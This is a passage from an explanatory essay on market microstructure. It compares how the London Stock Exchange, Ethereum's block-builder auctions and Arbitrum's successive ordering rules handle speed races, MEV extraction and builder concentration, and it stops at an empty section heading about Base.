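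This method assumes that other markets resemble London's. Nearly $2.8 billion of the 2018 total comes from three American exchange groups, yet the United States had 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other trading venues, so prices there have many more chances to differ between venues. The calculation also covers only shares and leaves out private trading venues known as dark pools. Budish later put the speed race at tens of billions of dollars a year, a rougher figure that is not limited to shares. The London data cannot confirm such a figure, and they describe the technology and firms of 2015.

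These costs are negligible for an ordinary saver, since 0.005 percent of a £10,000 trade is 50 pence. Aquilina and colleagues therefore see some truth both in the writer Michael Lewis's claim that the market "is rigged" and in a lobbyist's reply that widespread latency arbitrage "is a myth". But a fund that trades billions would notice a 17 percent saving, and the profits go to a small number of firms.

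### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and process them together in a sealed auction with a single price. The exchange adds up all the offers to buy and sell and finds a price at which the quantities match. It ignores which orders arrived first within the interval.

Firm A is again offering 1,000 shares at 100.5 pence when news raises their value to 104. Under this design, A's cancellation only has to arrive before the interval ends. If A is 10 microseconds slower than its fastest rival, the difference matters only when the news comes so late that the rival can still act before the auction and A can't. That period lasts 10 microseconds, or one ten-thousandth of the interval, so in the model the speed advantage is worth one ten-thousandth of what it was worth in the continuous market.

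Even if A fails to cancel in time, the snipers now have to outbid one another:

| Firm | Order | Price limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Sell 1,000 | At least 100.5p | Sells 1,000 |
| B | Buy 1,000 | At most 103.5p | Buys nothing |
| C | Buy 1,000 | At most 103.8p | Buys nothing |
| D | Buy 1,000 | At most 103.9p | Buys 1,000 |

The price at which supply equals demand lies between 103.8 and 103.9 pence. D gains at most 0.2 pence a share, compared with 3.5 pence for the winner of the original race, and A receives nearly the full value of its shares. B would have bought nothing even if it had sent its order first.

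So an exchange can remove most of the advantage of speed without identifying fast traders. A batch auction also discourages duplicate orders, which a lottery would reward. If the exchange picked one message at random from each interval, a firm could send the same order many times to improve its chances, like the theatre's bot with its extra slips. In the auction, ten copies of D's order would only commit D to buying ten times as many shares. London's exchange knows its members and could probably spot such duplicates, but a blockchain that orders transactions from anonymous accounts could not rely on spotting them.

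The auction still rewards other capabilities. A firm that estimates the value of the shares more accurately knows how much to bid, and one with more money can trade more. Speed keeps some value too, because a firm that needs a second to react will miss several auctions.

The designer also has to choose the interval between auctions. Budish and colleagues originally suggested one second and later a tenth of a second. Longer intervals further reduce the advantage of speed but make everyone wait longer. Earlier economists had proposed as few as three auctions a day, which Budish and colleagues considered too drastic because it might, for example, disrupt markets in derivatives, whose prices depend on those of the underlying shares. They expected that ordinary investors would hardly notice auctions held every second. They also thought fixed intervals would give the exchange's computers time to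 finish processing one set of orders before the next and give regulators a clearer record of events.

### Objections to batching

High-frequency traders reply that they make trading cheaper for everyone, and good evidence supports part of this claim. Aquilina and colleagues themselves write that the change from human to electronic trading clearly reduced trading costs, and in their data the six fastest firms supplied 42 percent of the liquidity taken in races. If batching drove those firms away, investors might lose more than they gained.

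However, batch auctions still allow fast trading, and they remove a cost that fast liquidity suppliers also bear. In London, the top six firms lost about 0.017% on average when somebody took their quotes in a race, and other firms lost about 0.019%. Outside races, both groups made a small profit from supplying liquidity. Budish and colleagues claim that spreads are wider than they need to be, not that they are wider than before electronic trading, so past improvements do not refute their claim.

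Private information held by some investors is a more serious problem. Batching protects a supplier against news that everyone sees, but it cannot protect A from an investor who knows that a company is about to announce poor results, so the spread must still cover losses to such investors. The estimate of 17 percent accounts for these losses, but it assumes that suppliers in a batch auction would charge only enough to break even. If they can add a markup when some investors are better informed, part of the saving goes to them instead of to investors.

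One possible remedy is to let traders make their orders depend on how far demand exceeds supply in the auction. A large imbalance suggests that some traders have information others lack, so suppliers could ask for a higher price when the imbalance is large and a lower one otherwise. This would make the auction more complicated. The objection makes the size of the benefit to investors less certain than the amount of sniping that batching would prevent, but it does not imply that the speed race would return.

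### Speed bumps

Exchanges have shown more interest in a smaller change, a deliberate delay known as a speed bump. If an exchange delays every message equally, the same trader wins the race slightly later, so a speed bump helps only if something can happen during the delay.

The American exchange IEX, which regulators approved in 2016, delays incoming messages by 350 microseconds. Investors can place orders whose prices follow the best prices on other exchanges, and IEX updates these orders without the delay. When a price changes elsewhere, a sniper may send an order to IEX at once, but by the time it gets through, IEX has already adjusted the price. The delay doesn't protect orders with a fixed price in this way, because their owners' cancellations are delayed too.

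Another American exchange, Cboe EDGA, proposed in 2019 to delay orders that take existing quotes but not cancellations. Under this rule, firm A could escape the snipers whenever its cancellation arrived within the period of the delay. The US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected the plan in 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the plan avoided unfair discrimination. The rule did not name any firms, and any firm could have posted quotes to gain the protection. But it treated two kinds of action differently, and anyone who knew the market could tell which firms specialised in each. If London had adopted it, the four firms that mainly snipe would have been the obvious losers. Batch auctions would also reduce those firms' profits, but they treat orders and cancellations alike.

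Aquilina and colleagues list further proposals for speed bumps from the Chicago Stock Exchange, the London Metal Exchange and ICE Futures, and report that regulators have no broad consensus about what to do. The continuous order book remains the most widely used design. In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading.

Exchanges also have a financial reason not to end the speed race. They sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own, and both are worth more when microseconds matter. According to *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a summary of a talk by Budish published by the investment firm a16z crypto, modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees. Switching to batch auctions would make an exchange's most profitable products less valuable.

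## Ethereum: open competition to build blocks, and the few who win it

Ethereum users' transactions wait in a public pool called the mempool, and whoever assembles the next block chooses which to include and in what order. Ethereum has no rule that the first to arrive trades first, as a stock exchange does. The choice can be worth a lot of money. The profit someone can make by including, leaving out or reordering transactions is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

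### A sandwich trade

Much of this profit comes from exchanges that exist only as software on Ethereum. Many of them use a pool of two currencies instead of an order book. Anyone can put in one currency and take out the other, as long as the product of the two amounts in the pool stays the same. Buying a currency leaves less of it in the pool, which raises its price for the next buyer.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 1,000,000 units of some coin, and Ann wants to spend 10 ETH. If nobody trades before her, the pool will then hold 1,010 ETH and 990,099 coins, so she gets 9,901 coins. She can't be sure that nobody will, so she tells the exchange to accept any result down to 9,700 coins, about 2 percent less. A bot sees her order in the mempool and arranges one trade directly before it and another directly after:

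| Step | ETH in the pool | Coins in the pool | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| The bot spends 10 ETH | 1,010 | 990,099 | The bot gets 9,901 coins |
| Ann spends 10 ETH | 1,020 | 980,392 | Ann gets 9,707 coins |
| The bot sells its 9,901 coins | 1,009.8 | 990,293 | The bot gets 10.2 ETH |

Ignoring fees, the bot makes about 0.2 ETH, and Ann gets 194 fewer coins than she would have without the bot, worth about the same amount. The bot can't take much more, because a noticeably larger first purchase would push Ann below her limit and the exchange would cancel her trade. Traders call the bot's pair of trades around Ann's a sandwich. The pool applies the same formula to both of them, and the bot profits only because it buys before Ann's purchase and sells after it.

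Some kinds of MEV are more useful than others. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value*, point out that traders who exploit price differences between exchanges bring those prices closer together, whereas sandwich attacks only make users' trades worse.

### From fee auctions to specialised builders

While Ethereum still had miners, a bot got ahead of Ann by offering a higher transaction fee, because miners' standard software put the highest offers first. If two bots wanted the same opportunity, each could see the other's offer in the mempool and replace its own with a higher one. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Philip Daian and colleagues, documented these contests and called them priority gas auctions. Gas is Ethereum's unit of computing work, and users pay for each unit. Wang and colleagues list the paper among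 the early studies that formalised MEV.

When bots competed for a profit of 0.2 ETH, each could gain by raising its fee as long as the fee stayed below 0.2 ETH, so most of the profit could end up with the miner. The losing bot often paid a fee too, because its failed transaction was still included in the block. Bots competed largely on fees, where traders on a stock exchange compete on speed, but a bot still had to respond to a rival's bid before the next block appeared.

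Miners could also reorder transactions themselves, without the bots. Validators, who have since replaced miners, can do the same, but some are much better at it than others. Yang, Nayak and Zhang (2024) explain in *Decentralization of Ethereum’s Builder Market* that extracting MEV takes capital, intelligence and computing resources that regular validators may not have. If the skilled validators earn more per block and add their earnings to their deposits, the protocol will also select them more often to propose blocks. Over time, a few could dominate the group that votes on which blocks the chain accepts, and the network's security depends on that group being large and independent.

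Ethereum's designers therefore split the job in two, which is called proposer-builder separation. The protocol still picks a validator at random to be the proposer for each twelve-second slot. But the proposer can let a builder choose and order the transactions. Builders are specialists who compete to assemble the most profitable block, and the winner pays the proposer for using its block.

Suppose the next block is worth 0.30 ETH to the best builder and 0.29 to the second best. Competition should push the winning bid to at least about 0.29, whoever proposes the block. A hobbyist with one computer and a firm with a trading desk would then earn the same for proposing it. Without builders, they might have earned 0.05 and 0.30. The designers accepted that block building would become specialised because this could keep validators' earnings equal. It doesn't help Ann, because the builder can still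 sandwich her trade or sell the chance to a bot's operator.

In practice, most proposers sell their blocks through software called MEV-Boost. Yang and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Builders send their blocks and bids to an intermediary called a relay, and can keep improving them throughout the slot.
2. The relay checks that each block really pays what its builder offered. It publishes the bid and the block's hash but keeps the contents secret, so the proposer can't copy the builder's work.
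3. The proposer signs the hash, normally the one with the highest bid. If it then proposes a different block, its signature serves as evidence against it and the protocol penalises it.
4. The relay hands over the full block.

### How a few builders came to win most auctions

Anyone may enter this auction, and the highest bid normally wins regardless of who made it. But Yang and colleagues found that three builders produced more than 90 percent of the blocks sold through MEV-Boost. MEV-Boost accounted for about 90 percent of all Ethereum blocks, so the three built roughly 80 percent of the total. Wang and colleagues cite a similar share, nearly 80 percent, for late 2023 and early 2024.

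Better software is part of the explanation, but Yang and colleagues focused on a more basic barrier, access to profitable transactions. Ann could protect herself from the bot by sending her order to builders through a private channel instead of the mempool. Many wallets and trading services offer such channels. Searchers, who specialise in finding MEV, also send their trades privately so that rivals can't copy them. From July 2023 onwards, this private order flow supplied more than 60 percent of the MEV in over half of each day's blocks, so builders who didn't receive it had fewer profitable transactions to include.

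Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters by removing one provider's transactions at a time from past auctions. They called a provider pivotal if, over a period longer than two weeks, the winner would have lost more than half of the auctions without it. Five providers met this definition.

Providers prefer builders with a reputation and an established market share because a dishonest builder could sandwich their users or imitate a searcher's trade. One of the five providers, MEV Blocker, required a share of 1 percent. A new builder has trouble gaining market share because it needs private transactions to win auctions. It can still win by bidding more than its blocks are worth. Yang and colleagues estimated that winning 1 percent of a day's auctions this way would have cost up to 1.4 ETH, which equaled or exceeded small builders' profits.

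The auction can still serve its purpose when it is this concentrated, because a few bidders are enough to keep the price high if they don't collude. Yang and colleagues checked this using complete records of 147,926 auctions between April and August 2023. In almost 89 percent of them, the winner paid at least what the runner-up could have extracted from its own block. The other auctions cost proposers 221 ETH, just under 1 percent of their total gains. But competition was weaker for the most valuable blocks, where builders' abilities also differed most.

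The market then became more concentrated. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, which uses data up to January 2025, reports that two builders, beaverbuild and Titan, won about 95 percent of auctions. Its author, Data Always, is a researcher at Flashbots, the company behind MEV-Boost. The analysis describes a speed race much like the one on stock exchanges. Leading builders had moved their computers closer to the relays. Between early 2023 and late 2024, the median time a bid stayed the highest fell from 84 milliseconds to 20, and the median increase over the previous bid fell from nearly 0.5 percent to 0.09 percent. In the summer of 2024, one relay effectively set a deadline 800 milliseconds into the slot, and bids arriving at 790 milliseconds were fifteen times as likely to win as those arriving at 810.

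Which of the two leaders won a block was often close to chance, but other builders usually lacked the transactions to compete. The London Stock Exchange had a similar pattern among its six fastest firms. The 95 percent figure may no longer hold, because Data Always later commented that a third builder, rsync, was winning back market share. The auction is still the normal way to produce a block. CVJ.CH's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026) puts MEV-Boost's share at over 88 percent of blocks, and *Empirical Analysis of TEE-Enabled Rollup Designs* (2026) cites about 90 percent for proposer-builder separation.

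The protocol can't easily remove the leaders' advantage, even with a rule that doesn't single out any firm. If it chose builders at random, as it chooses proposers, one firm could enter under many names unless each entry required a deposit. A builder with poor access to transactions could also sell its turn to a better one, as proposers do now. Private order flow depends on agreements made outside Ethereum, so a rule about blocks doesn't govern it.

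### Writing the auction into the protocol

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will change how the auction works but not who is likely to win it. MEV-Boost relies on relays that could suppress bids or fail to deliver a block, and the protocol cannot check their conduct. Glamsterdam includes EIP-7732, a proposal that moves the exchange between proposer and builder into the protocol. Developers call this enshrined proposer-builder separation, or ePBS.

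According to *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (2025), the proposer publishes the winning builder's commitment to a block at the start of the slot, and the builder reveals the contents after other validators have attested to it. A committee of validators reports whether the builder revealed them on time (Frances, *Ethereum News*, 2026). Builders have to put up money in advance, so the proposer gets paid even if the contents are never revealed. The review *SoK* (2025) notes that this requirement favours well-funded builders, a few of whom could still monopolise block production.

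The new system is not yet running on Ethereum's main network. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the previous upgrade, Fusaka, went live on the main network in December 2025, and that Glamsterdam had reached only one public test network, Sepolia, by late November 2026. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Unchained, gives 26 January 2027 as a tentative date for Glamsterdam's launch on the main network.

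Wang and colleagues argue that ePBS will increase concentration. They begin with a block that has room for three transactions. An honest builder fills it with the three that offer the highest fees, 30, 20 and 15, for a total of 65. Another transaction offers only 5, but a builder could make 50 by attacking it. A builder willing to do so includes that transaction, its own attack and the transaction that pays 30. This block is worth 85, so its builder can outbid the honest one.

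An auction therefore selects for extraction. Let θ be the share of candidate blocks that contain an attack, and let ω be how many times more likely such a block is to win. Wang and colleagues calculate the share of winning blocks that contain an attack as

ωθ / (1 + θ(ω − 1))

If half of the candidate blocks contain an attack and those blocks are three times as likely to win as the others, three quarters of the winning blocks will contain one. If the protocol instead picks a validator at random and lets it build its own block, the share remains one half. This is a serious objection for users like Ann.

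The paper's main result is less convincing. Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 blocks with 50 builders and 50 proposers, and compared them with 50 validators who built their own blocks. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one participant earns almost everything. It was 0.17 for validators who built their own blocks and 0.84 for builders under ePBS. But most Ethereum validators already sell their blocks through MEV-Boost, and Wang and colleagues say that ePBS keeps the same type of auction. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of block auctions in general, but little about what will change when Glamsterdam replaces one auction with another.

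The coefficient of 0.84 also describes how builders divide the small part of the money they keep. In the simulation, winning bids averaged about 95 percent of what the block was worth to the winner and went to proposers the protocol had drawn at random. In a longer simulation, a validator with 256 ETH that built its own blocks without exploiting MEV at first needed 3,366 blocks to earn 100 ETH, while a proposer that sold its blocks under ePBS needed 3,112. Ordinary validators gained from the separation, as its designers intended. Builders that exploited MEV and also staked their profits grew fastest, needing 2,517 blocks, so the separation protects equality less well when the same firm is both builder and validator.

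### Guaranteed inclusion

A dominant builder can also leave somebody's transaction out of its blocks. In January 2025, beaverbuild and Titan together built about 85 percent of all blocks. At those shares, a transaction that both refused and everyone else accepted would wait nearly a minute and a half on average, and longer if other builders also refused it. That delay is a nuisance for an ordinary payment, but it could be costly for someone who has to repay a loan before a deadline.

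Fork-Choice Enforced Inclusion Lists (FOCIL, or EIP-7805) would address this problem. In each slot, the protocol would draw sixteen validators at random, and each would list transactions from the mempool that the next block must contain. Other validators would reject a block that ignored the lists. One willing validator among the sixteen can be enough to get a transaction included. If 80 percent of all validators refused to list a transaction, the chance that all sixteen would refuse is 0.8<sup>16</sup>, or about 3 percent. If 90 percent refused, the chance would be about 19 percent in one slot and less than 4 percent in two consecutive slots. A supporter quoted by Bankless counts seventeen routes into a block, the sixteen validators and the proposer, and expects inclusion "almost certainly within 1-2 slots", provided that another proposal, EIP-8141, extends the guarantee to more complex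 transactions.

The proposal's two champions, Thiery and Song (2025), write in *FOCIL Readiness for Hegotá* that it strengthens Ethereum's credible neutrality by ensuring that any valid transaction gets into the chain in good time. The rule fits Buterin's definition well because it applies to any valid transaction, regardless of who sent it or whether a builder can profit from it.

FOCIL, however, does not yet cover private MEV transactions or blobs, the large packets of data that other networks store on Ethereum, according to Benjamin's *Ethereum Developers Set Key Target for Upcoming Hegota Upgrade*. More contentiously, validators might have to accept blocks containing transactions from people under US sanctions. Yellow's *Buterin Lays Out Multi-Stage Plan To Fight Block Builder Centralization And MEV* reports that critics fear legal trouble for the people who run validators. Exempting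 sanctioned addresses can't resolve this objection, because the rule would then have to name the people it excludes.

Developers have now postponed the proposal twice. They first moved it out of the Glamsterdam upgrade to keep Glamsterdam manageable, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 8* (2026). It then became a main feature of the next upgrade, Hegotá. The Foundation still rated it "must-ship" in September 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026). On 3 December its supporters withdrew it to free up time for defences against quantum computers and AI-assisted attacks on cryptography. Julian Ma, a researcher who had spent a year on FOCIL, told The Block that the withdrawal showed how heavily Ethereum was prioritising the new work (*‘Big comms failure’*, 2026).

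Basis Desk reports that all six teams that write Ethereum's transaction-processing (execution) software supported the withdrawal, and that formal confirmation was due the following week. Urgency was one reason, but one developer also found the proposal too complex, and another considered its current design unready. The proposal was meant to make Ethereum more neutral, but it ran into trouble partly because it was not simple enough, and simplicity is Buterin's third rule for credible neutrality. Without it, getting a transaction included still depends on finding a willing builder or a proposer who builds its own block.

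### Leaving the order to the best builder

FOCIL would not protect Ann from the sandwich. A builder who profits from sandwiches already wants her trade in the block. If her trade appeared on a list, the builder would have to include it but could still place the bot's trades before and after it.

Buterin addressed both problems in a March 2026 post, which Yellow summarises. He accepted that ePBS would not stop a few builders from dominating, and he described FOCIL as a first step towards having many participants build each block. He also sketched a more speculative version, "Big FOCIL", with lists long enough to cover every transaction. A builder's job might then shrink to ordering the transactions that offer MEV, such as trades between exchanges. This would take much of builders' power away, but the most profitable part of the work would still go to whoever does it best.

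Ethereum's designers guarantee inclusion but not position for a practical reason. If a block has enough room, every valid transaction can get in, so a rule can guarantee inclusion to everyone. Only one transaction can come first, and any rule for choosing it will favour something, whether money, speed or luck. The designers therefore promise equal treatment where everyone can have it, and let builders compete over position. Ann's loss shows that position can matter to people who never meant to compete.

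To prevent sandwiches, Buterin pointed to encrypted mempools. Ann would send her order in a form nobody could read until it was in a block. The bot could not tell whether she was buying or selling, or how much, so it would not know which trade to make before hers. This would remove the bot's advantage in spotting her order, and it would not restrict who may build or trade. Encryption might also open the builder market a little, because providers withhold transactions from unknown builders partly for fear that those builders will misuse what they see.

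It would leave other advantages in place. Builders and searchers can see price differences between exchanges without reading anyone's pending order, so they could still race to exploit them. The server that forwards Ann's order from her wallet could also read it before it reaches the mempool, unless she has already encrypted it. According to Yellow, encrypted mempools and private routes into the network are both still open research problems, and Ethereum's roadmap has no finished design for either.

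Yang and colleagues distinguish two schools of thought on MEV. One tries to give everybody a share of it, as MEV-Boost does for validators. The other orders transactions by a fixed rule, such as first in, first out, which Arbitrum originally used.

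## Arbitrum: three successive rules for ordering transactions

Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum network, processes transactions cheaply outside Ethereum, then posts them there in compressed batches. A single computer, the sequencer, receives all the transactions and decides their order. It keeps them private until then, so no bot can see Ann's trade in time to sandwich it. Traders can still compete for opportunities that everyone sees, especially price differences between an exchange on Arbitrum and a large conventional crypto exchange such as Binance.

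The sequencer has settled this competition by three successive rules, each the same for everyone. Until April 2025 it processed transactions in order of arrival. It then gave a head start to whichever trader had bought one, and since 23 September 2026 it has processed transactions with the highest fees first.

### Racing with copies

Faster cables and chips help traders less on Arbitrum than on a stock exchange, because messages to Arbitrum's sequencer pass through gateways and relays that add random delays. Traders instead sent the same transaction many times, hoping one copy would arrive first, as the risk consultancy Chaos Labs described in its *Timeboost Risk Analysis*. The other copies failed but still took up space and often cost a fee.

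Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, model this race. Under their assumptions about the delays, a trader who sends *k* of the *K* copies has a *k*/*K* chance of being first. This is Bitcoin's proportional rule, with copies in place of guesses. Each trader keeps adding copies until one more would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize. With *N* equal traders, a prize of *V* and a cost of *C* per copy, each sends

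*k* = (*N* − 1)/*N*² · *V*/*C*

If four traders compete for $10 and each copy costs 10 cents, each trader sends about 19 copies. Together they spend $7.50 on about 75 copies, all but one of which fail, and share the remaining $2.50.

### Timeboost sells a head start

On 17 April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctioned an express lane one minute at a time. Traders had 45 seconds to submit sealed bids, and bidding closed 15 seconds before the minute began. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, or a minimum of 0.001 ETH if nobody else had bid that much. During that minute, the sequencer processed the winner's transactions as they arrived and delayed everyone else's by 200 milliseconds. If nobody bought the lane, there was no delay. Most of the money went to the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), through which holders of Arbitrum's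 token vote on the network's rules and spending.

Capponi and Zhu's model supports using such an auction. Traders who lose it send fewer copies, because even a quick one will probably arrive too late. The winner sends more copies than each loser, but the total falls. The network collects less from failed copies, but the auction revenue more than covers the loss.

Early data give reasonable evidence that the auction initially reduced duplicate transactions. Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other networks in the two months before and after the auction launched, counting near-identical transactions that the same sender repeated within two seconds. Repeats fell on Arbitrum relative to the other networks, and revenue rose. A simpler before-and-after comparison on Arbitrum alone implies that repeats fell by 36 to 44 percent, depending on which market conditions the calculation accounts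 for. The data end in June 2025, when the market for the lane was still new.

Blockworks reported that Entropy Advisors, a firm that advises the DAO, estimated the revenue opportunity at about $30 million. Chaos Labs also expected revenue to rise, provided at least two independent bidders competed, but warned that a small group might dominate the auctions or even collude. It was less worried about winners reselling access, because it thought resale would make the lane more valuable and raise auction prices.

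### Three buyers and many failures

The fullest record of what happened is *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) by Messias and Ferreira Torres, in its October 2026 version. It covers 48.5 million express-lane transactions and about 494,000 auctions. Its data begin on 1 January 2025, three and a half months before the lane opened on 17 April, so the earliest data only show Arbitrum without the lane. The auction data cover just under a year, ending on 13 April 2026.

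Three participants won 99.74 percent of the auctions. Two, Wintermute and Selini Capital, are trading firms that mainly exploit price differences between Arbitrum and conventional exchanges. The third, Kairos, is a service that buys the lane and resells access to it. Only 40 addresses placed a bid, and the median auction received two bids.

The lane suited the two trading firms because their trades depend on reacting quickly to outside prices, and they could make many of them in a minute. A searcher on Arbitrum's governance forum explained that competing with Wintermute was impossible because, although anyone can buy the same minute, a firm with more capital can make more trades in it and can therefore afford a higher bid. The searcher's rational choice was to stop bidding. Timeboost had made capital more valuable and a quick connection less valuable.

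About 30 percent of express-lane transactions failed. Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost moved spam from the ordinary queue into the lane, but their figures suggest that it moved only part of the spam. Before the launch, 13.83 percent of all transactions on Arbitrum failed. Afterwards, 12.61 percent did, with 11.23 percent failing in the ordinary queue and 1.38 percent in the lane. Failures in the lane thus offset about half of the drop in the ordinary queue. These figures don't contradict Capponi and Zhu's finding, because a before-and-after comparison can't isolate Timeboost's effect and a failed transaction need not be a duplicate.

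The auctions brought the DAO 2,442.84 ETH, or about $7.1 million. For much of the year, a minute sold for an average of roughly $10 to $30, but after Kairos took over in February 2026, the seven-day average fell to $5.65, and many minutes sold for only a few dollars.

### The difficulty of pricing the next minute

A bidder in Timeboost had to decide what the lane was worth before knowing what would happen during the minute it was open. *TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compares bids with estimated profits in August 2025, valuing each purchase at the Binance price five seconds later. The correlation between the winning bid and the profit made in that minute was 0.32 for Wintermute and 0.26 for Selini, where 1 would mean that profits rose exactly in line with bids. Bidders could recognise a busy period but could not tell which minute would be profitable.

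Someone who only occasionally spots an opportunity has little use for a whole minute of control over the lane. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that winners used the lane in an average of only about 11 percent of the blocks they controlled, which left unused access that a reseller could sell.

### Kairos

Kairos bought control of the express lane for a minute at a time and sold access by the transaction. It collected transactions for about 100 milliseconds, put the most profitable ones first and sent the batch through the lane. For trades against conventional exchanges, it offered a separate, quicker route that customers paid for outside the blockchain.

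*Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (2026), by Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, examines the effect of resale on Arbitrum's auction. In early February 2026, Wintermute and Selini together won 98 percent of the auctions. On 12 February they stopped competing for the lane and began using it through Kairos. Over the next six days, Kairos won 99.6 percent of the auctions. It usually bid 0.004 ETH and mostly paid little more than the minimum of 0.001 ETH.

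For part of that period, an unknown bidder offered 0.00397 ETH in every auction. Kairos still won most of them, but under the second-price rule it paid 0.00397 ETH instead of about 0.001. One serious rival was enough to make Kairos pay a competitive price for the lane.

Arbitrum raised the minimum bid to 0.0075 ETH on 18 February. In the following week, only 194 minutes, less than 2 percent of the total, received a bid, and Arbitrum restored the old minimum on 25 February. Wintermute and Selini then returned to most auctions but generally bid low. The median payment settled at about 15 percent of the winning bid, compared with 63 percent before the switch.

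With resale, Öz and colleagues found the same two firms making broadly similar profits while the DAO received less, which is what weaker competition would produce. If resale had made the lane more useful by giving each moment to whoever valued it most, more traders should have used it and total profits should have risen. The researchers found no evidence of an explicit agreement between the firms. The firms' payments to Kairos are private, so it is unclear how they and Kairos divided the savings. *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails*, a summary of the study, puts at least as much weight on weak competition as on selling the lane in advance.

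Chaos Labs had been right about the risk of a few dominant bidders, but resale did not raise auction prices as it had expected. Its forecast would make sense if many traders had been competing to supply the reseller's customers. But there were only two large customers, and they could stop bidding against each other and use the same supplier.

Messias and Ferreira Torres suggest several fixes, including shorter rounds, a random draw among the highest bidders and a limit on how often one participant can win. Either trading firm could evade that limit by bidding under several identities (a Sybil attack) unless Arbitrum checked identities or required deposits.

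### The priority gas auction

The DAO voted to replace Timeboost instead. The new rule took effect on 23 September 2026, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61*. Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum's software, described the design in its proposal to the DAO, *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026).

Arbitrum produces a block every 250 milliseconds, and the new rule divides this time into *K* rounds, currently two of 125 milliseconds each. Transactions that arrive during one round wait for the next to begin. The sequencer then sorts them by the extra fee offered per unit of gas, highest first, and adds them to the block until it is full or the round ends. If two transactions have the same fee, the one that arrived earlier goes first.

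Suppose Ann and three trading firms send transactions in the same round. Firm B would have held the express lane under Timeboost. Fees are in gwei (billionths of an ETH), and in this example they affect the order only under the new rule.

| Sender | Arrival | Fee per unit of gas | First come, first served | Timeboost | Priority gas auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 0 ms | None | 1st | 2nd | 4th |
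| Firm C | 10 ms | 3 gwei | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Firm B | 20 ms | 1 gwei | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Firm D | 50 ms | 1 gwei | 4th | 4th | 3rd |

Each of the three rules satisfies anonymity, because the order depends only on arrival times, fees and bids for the express lane.

When blocks are full, someone who offers no extra fee could wait a long time. The sequencer therefore raises the rank of every transaction still waiting at the end of a round by *p*/(2*K*), where *p* is the priority of the last transaction it included. Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* explains that these boosts add up from round to round and never change what the sender pays.

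Suppose *K* is 2 and *p* stays at 2 gwei. Ann's transaction offers no extra fee and gains 2/4, or 0.5 gwei, in each round that it has to wait:

| Rounds waited | Time | Ann's rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 125 ms | 0.5 gwei |
| 2 | 250 ms | 1 gwei |
| 3 | 375 ms | 1.5 gwei |
| 4 | 500 ms | 2 gwei |

After four rounds, or half a second, her transaction reaches the same rank as the last one to get in, and it goes ahead of any newer transaction with that rank because it arrived earlier. In general, reaching that rank takes 2*K* rounds of 250/*K* milliseconds each, so the wait is half a second for any *K* as long as *p* is steady.

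The boost protects Ann from being left out for long, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum wait. If *p* rose by a quarter in every round, she would never catch up, but *p* would then be growing about sixfold every second, which could hardly last. The boost also does little for a trader in a race, who needs to be first, not just included in the block.

### Arguments in the DAO

Supporters of the change wanted more traders to be able to compete. A searcher can now bid for one transaction when an opportunity appears, using a standard fee field that other networks also have. Cornell Blockchain, a delegate (someone who votes on behalf of other token holders), said it opposed three parties monopolising Timeboost. L2BEAT's governance team thought Timeboost's complexity had limited participation and that the replacement was easier to understand and use.

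Revenue was another reason. Entropy Advisors said in the proposal's forum discussion that 87 percent of arbitrage between exchanges on Arbitrum bypassed the express lane. Timeboost was capturing 1.74 percent of the revenue from such trades, compared with 7.34 percent for priority fees on Base, another network built on Ethereum, and 28.83 percent for MEV-Boost on Ethereum itself. Timeboost's income had fallen to a rate of about $2 million a year since Kairos's rise. Under the new rule, 97 percent of priority fees go to the DAO and 3 percent to a fund for developers.

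Some participants asked whether bots would now be able to sandwich ordinary trades, as on Ethereum. Offchain Labs replied that transactions remain private until the sequencer has ordered them. GMX, a trading platform on Arbitrum, accepted this answer and voted in favour. The answer is convincing as long as nobody at the sequencer leaks or uses the transactions, but the ordering rule cannot ensure that.

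The objection about *K* is harder to answer. For two years the sequencer's operator may set it anywhere from 1 to 10 without another vote. One participant called this significant unilateral control and wanted a public announcement before any change. A higher *K* shortens the round, which makes speed matter more. As in a batch auction on a stock exchange, a small lead matters only near the end of a round. A lead of 10 milliseconds matters during 8 percent of a 125-millisecond round, but during 40 percent of the 25-millisecond round that results if *K* is 10. Offchain Labs notes that beyond some point, a higher *K* turns the auction back into first in, first out. An operator who knew which traders were fast could therefore help them by raising *K*, without naming anyone.

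The DAO combined the proposal with another, Fast Feed, in a single final vote. The sequencer now has a faster feed for publishing newly ordered transactions after every round. NewsBTC's *Arbitrum Fast Feed Proposal Would Route 97% Of Revenue To DAO Treasury* (2026) reported that 97% of the feed's revenue would go to the DAO's treasury, so the DAO would earn money from fast data, as a stock exchange does.

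### What Base suggests about the new rule

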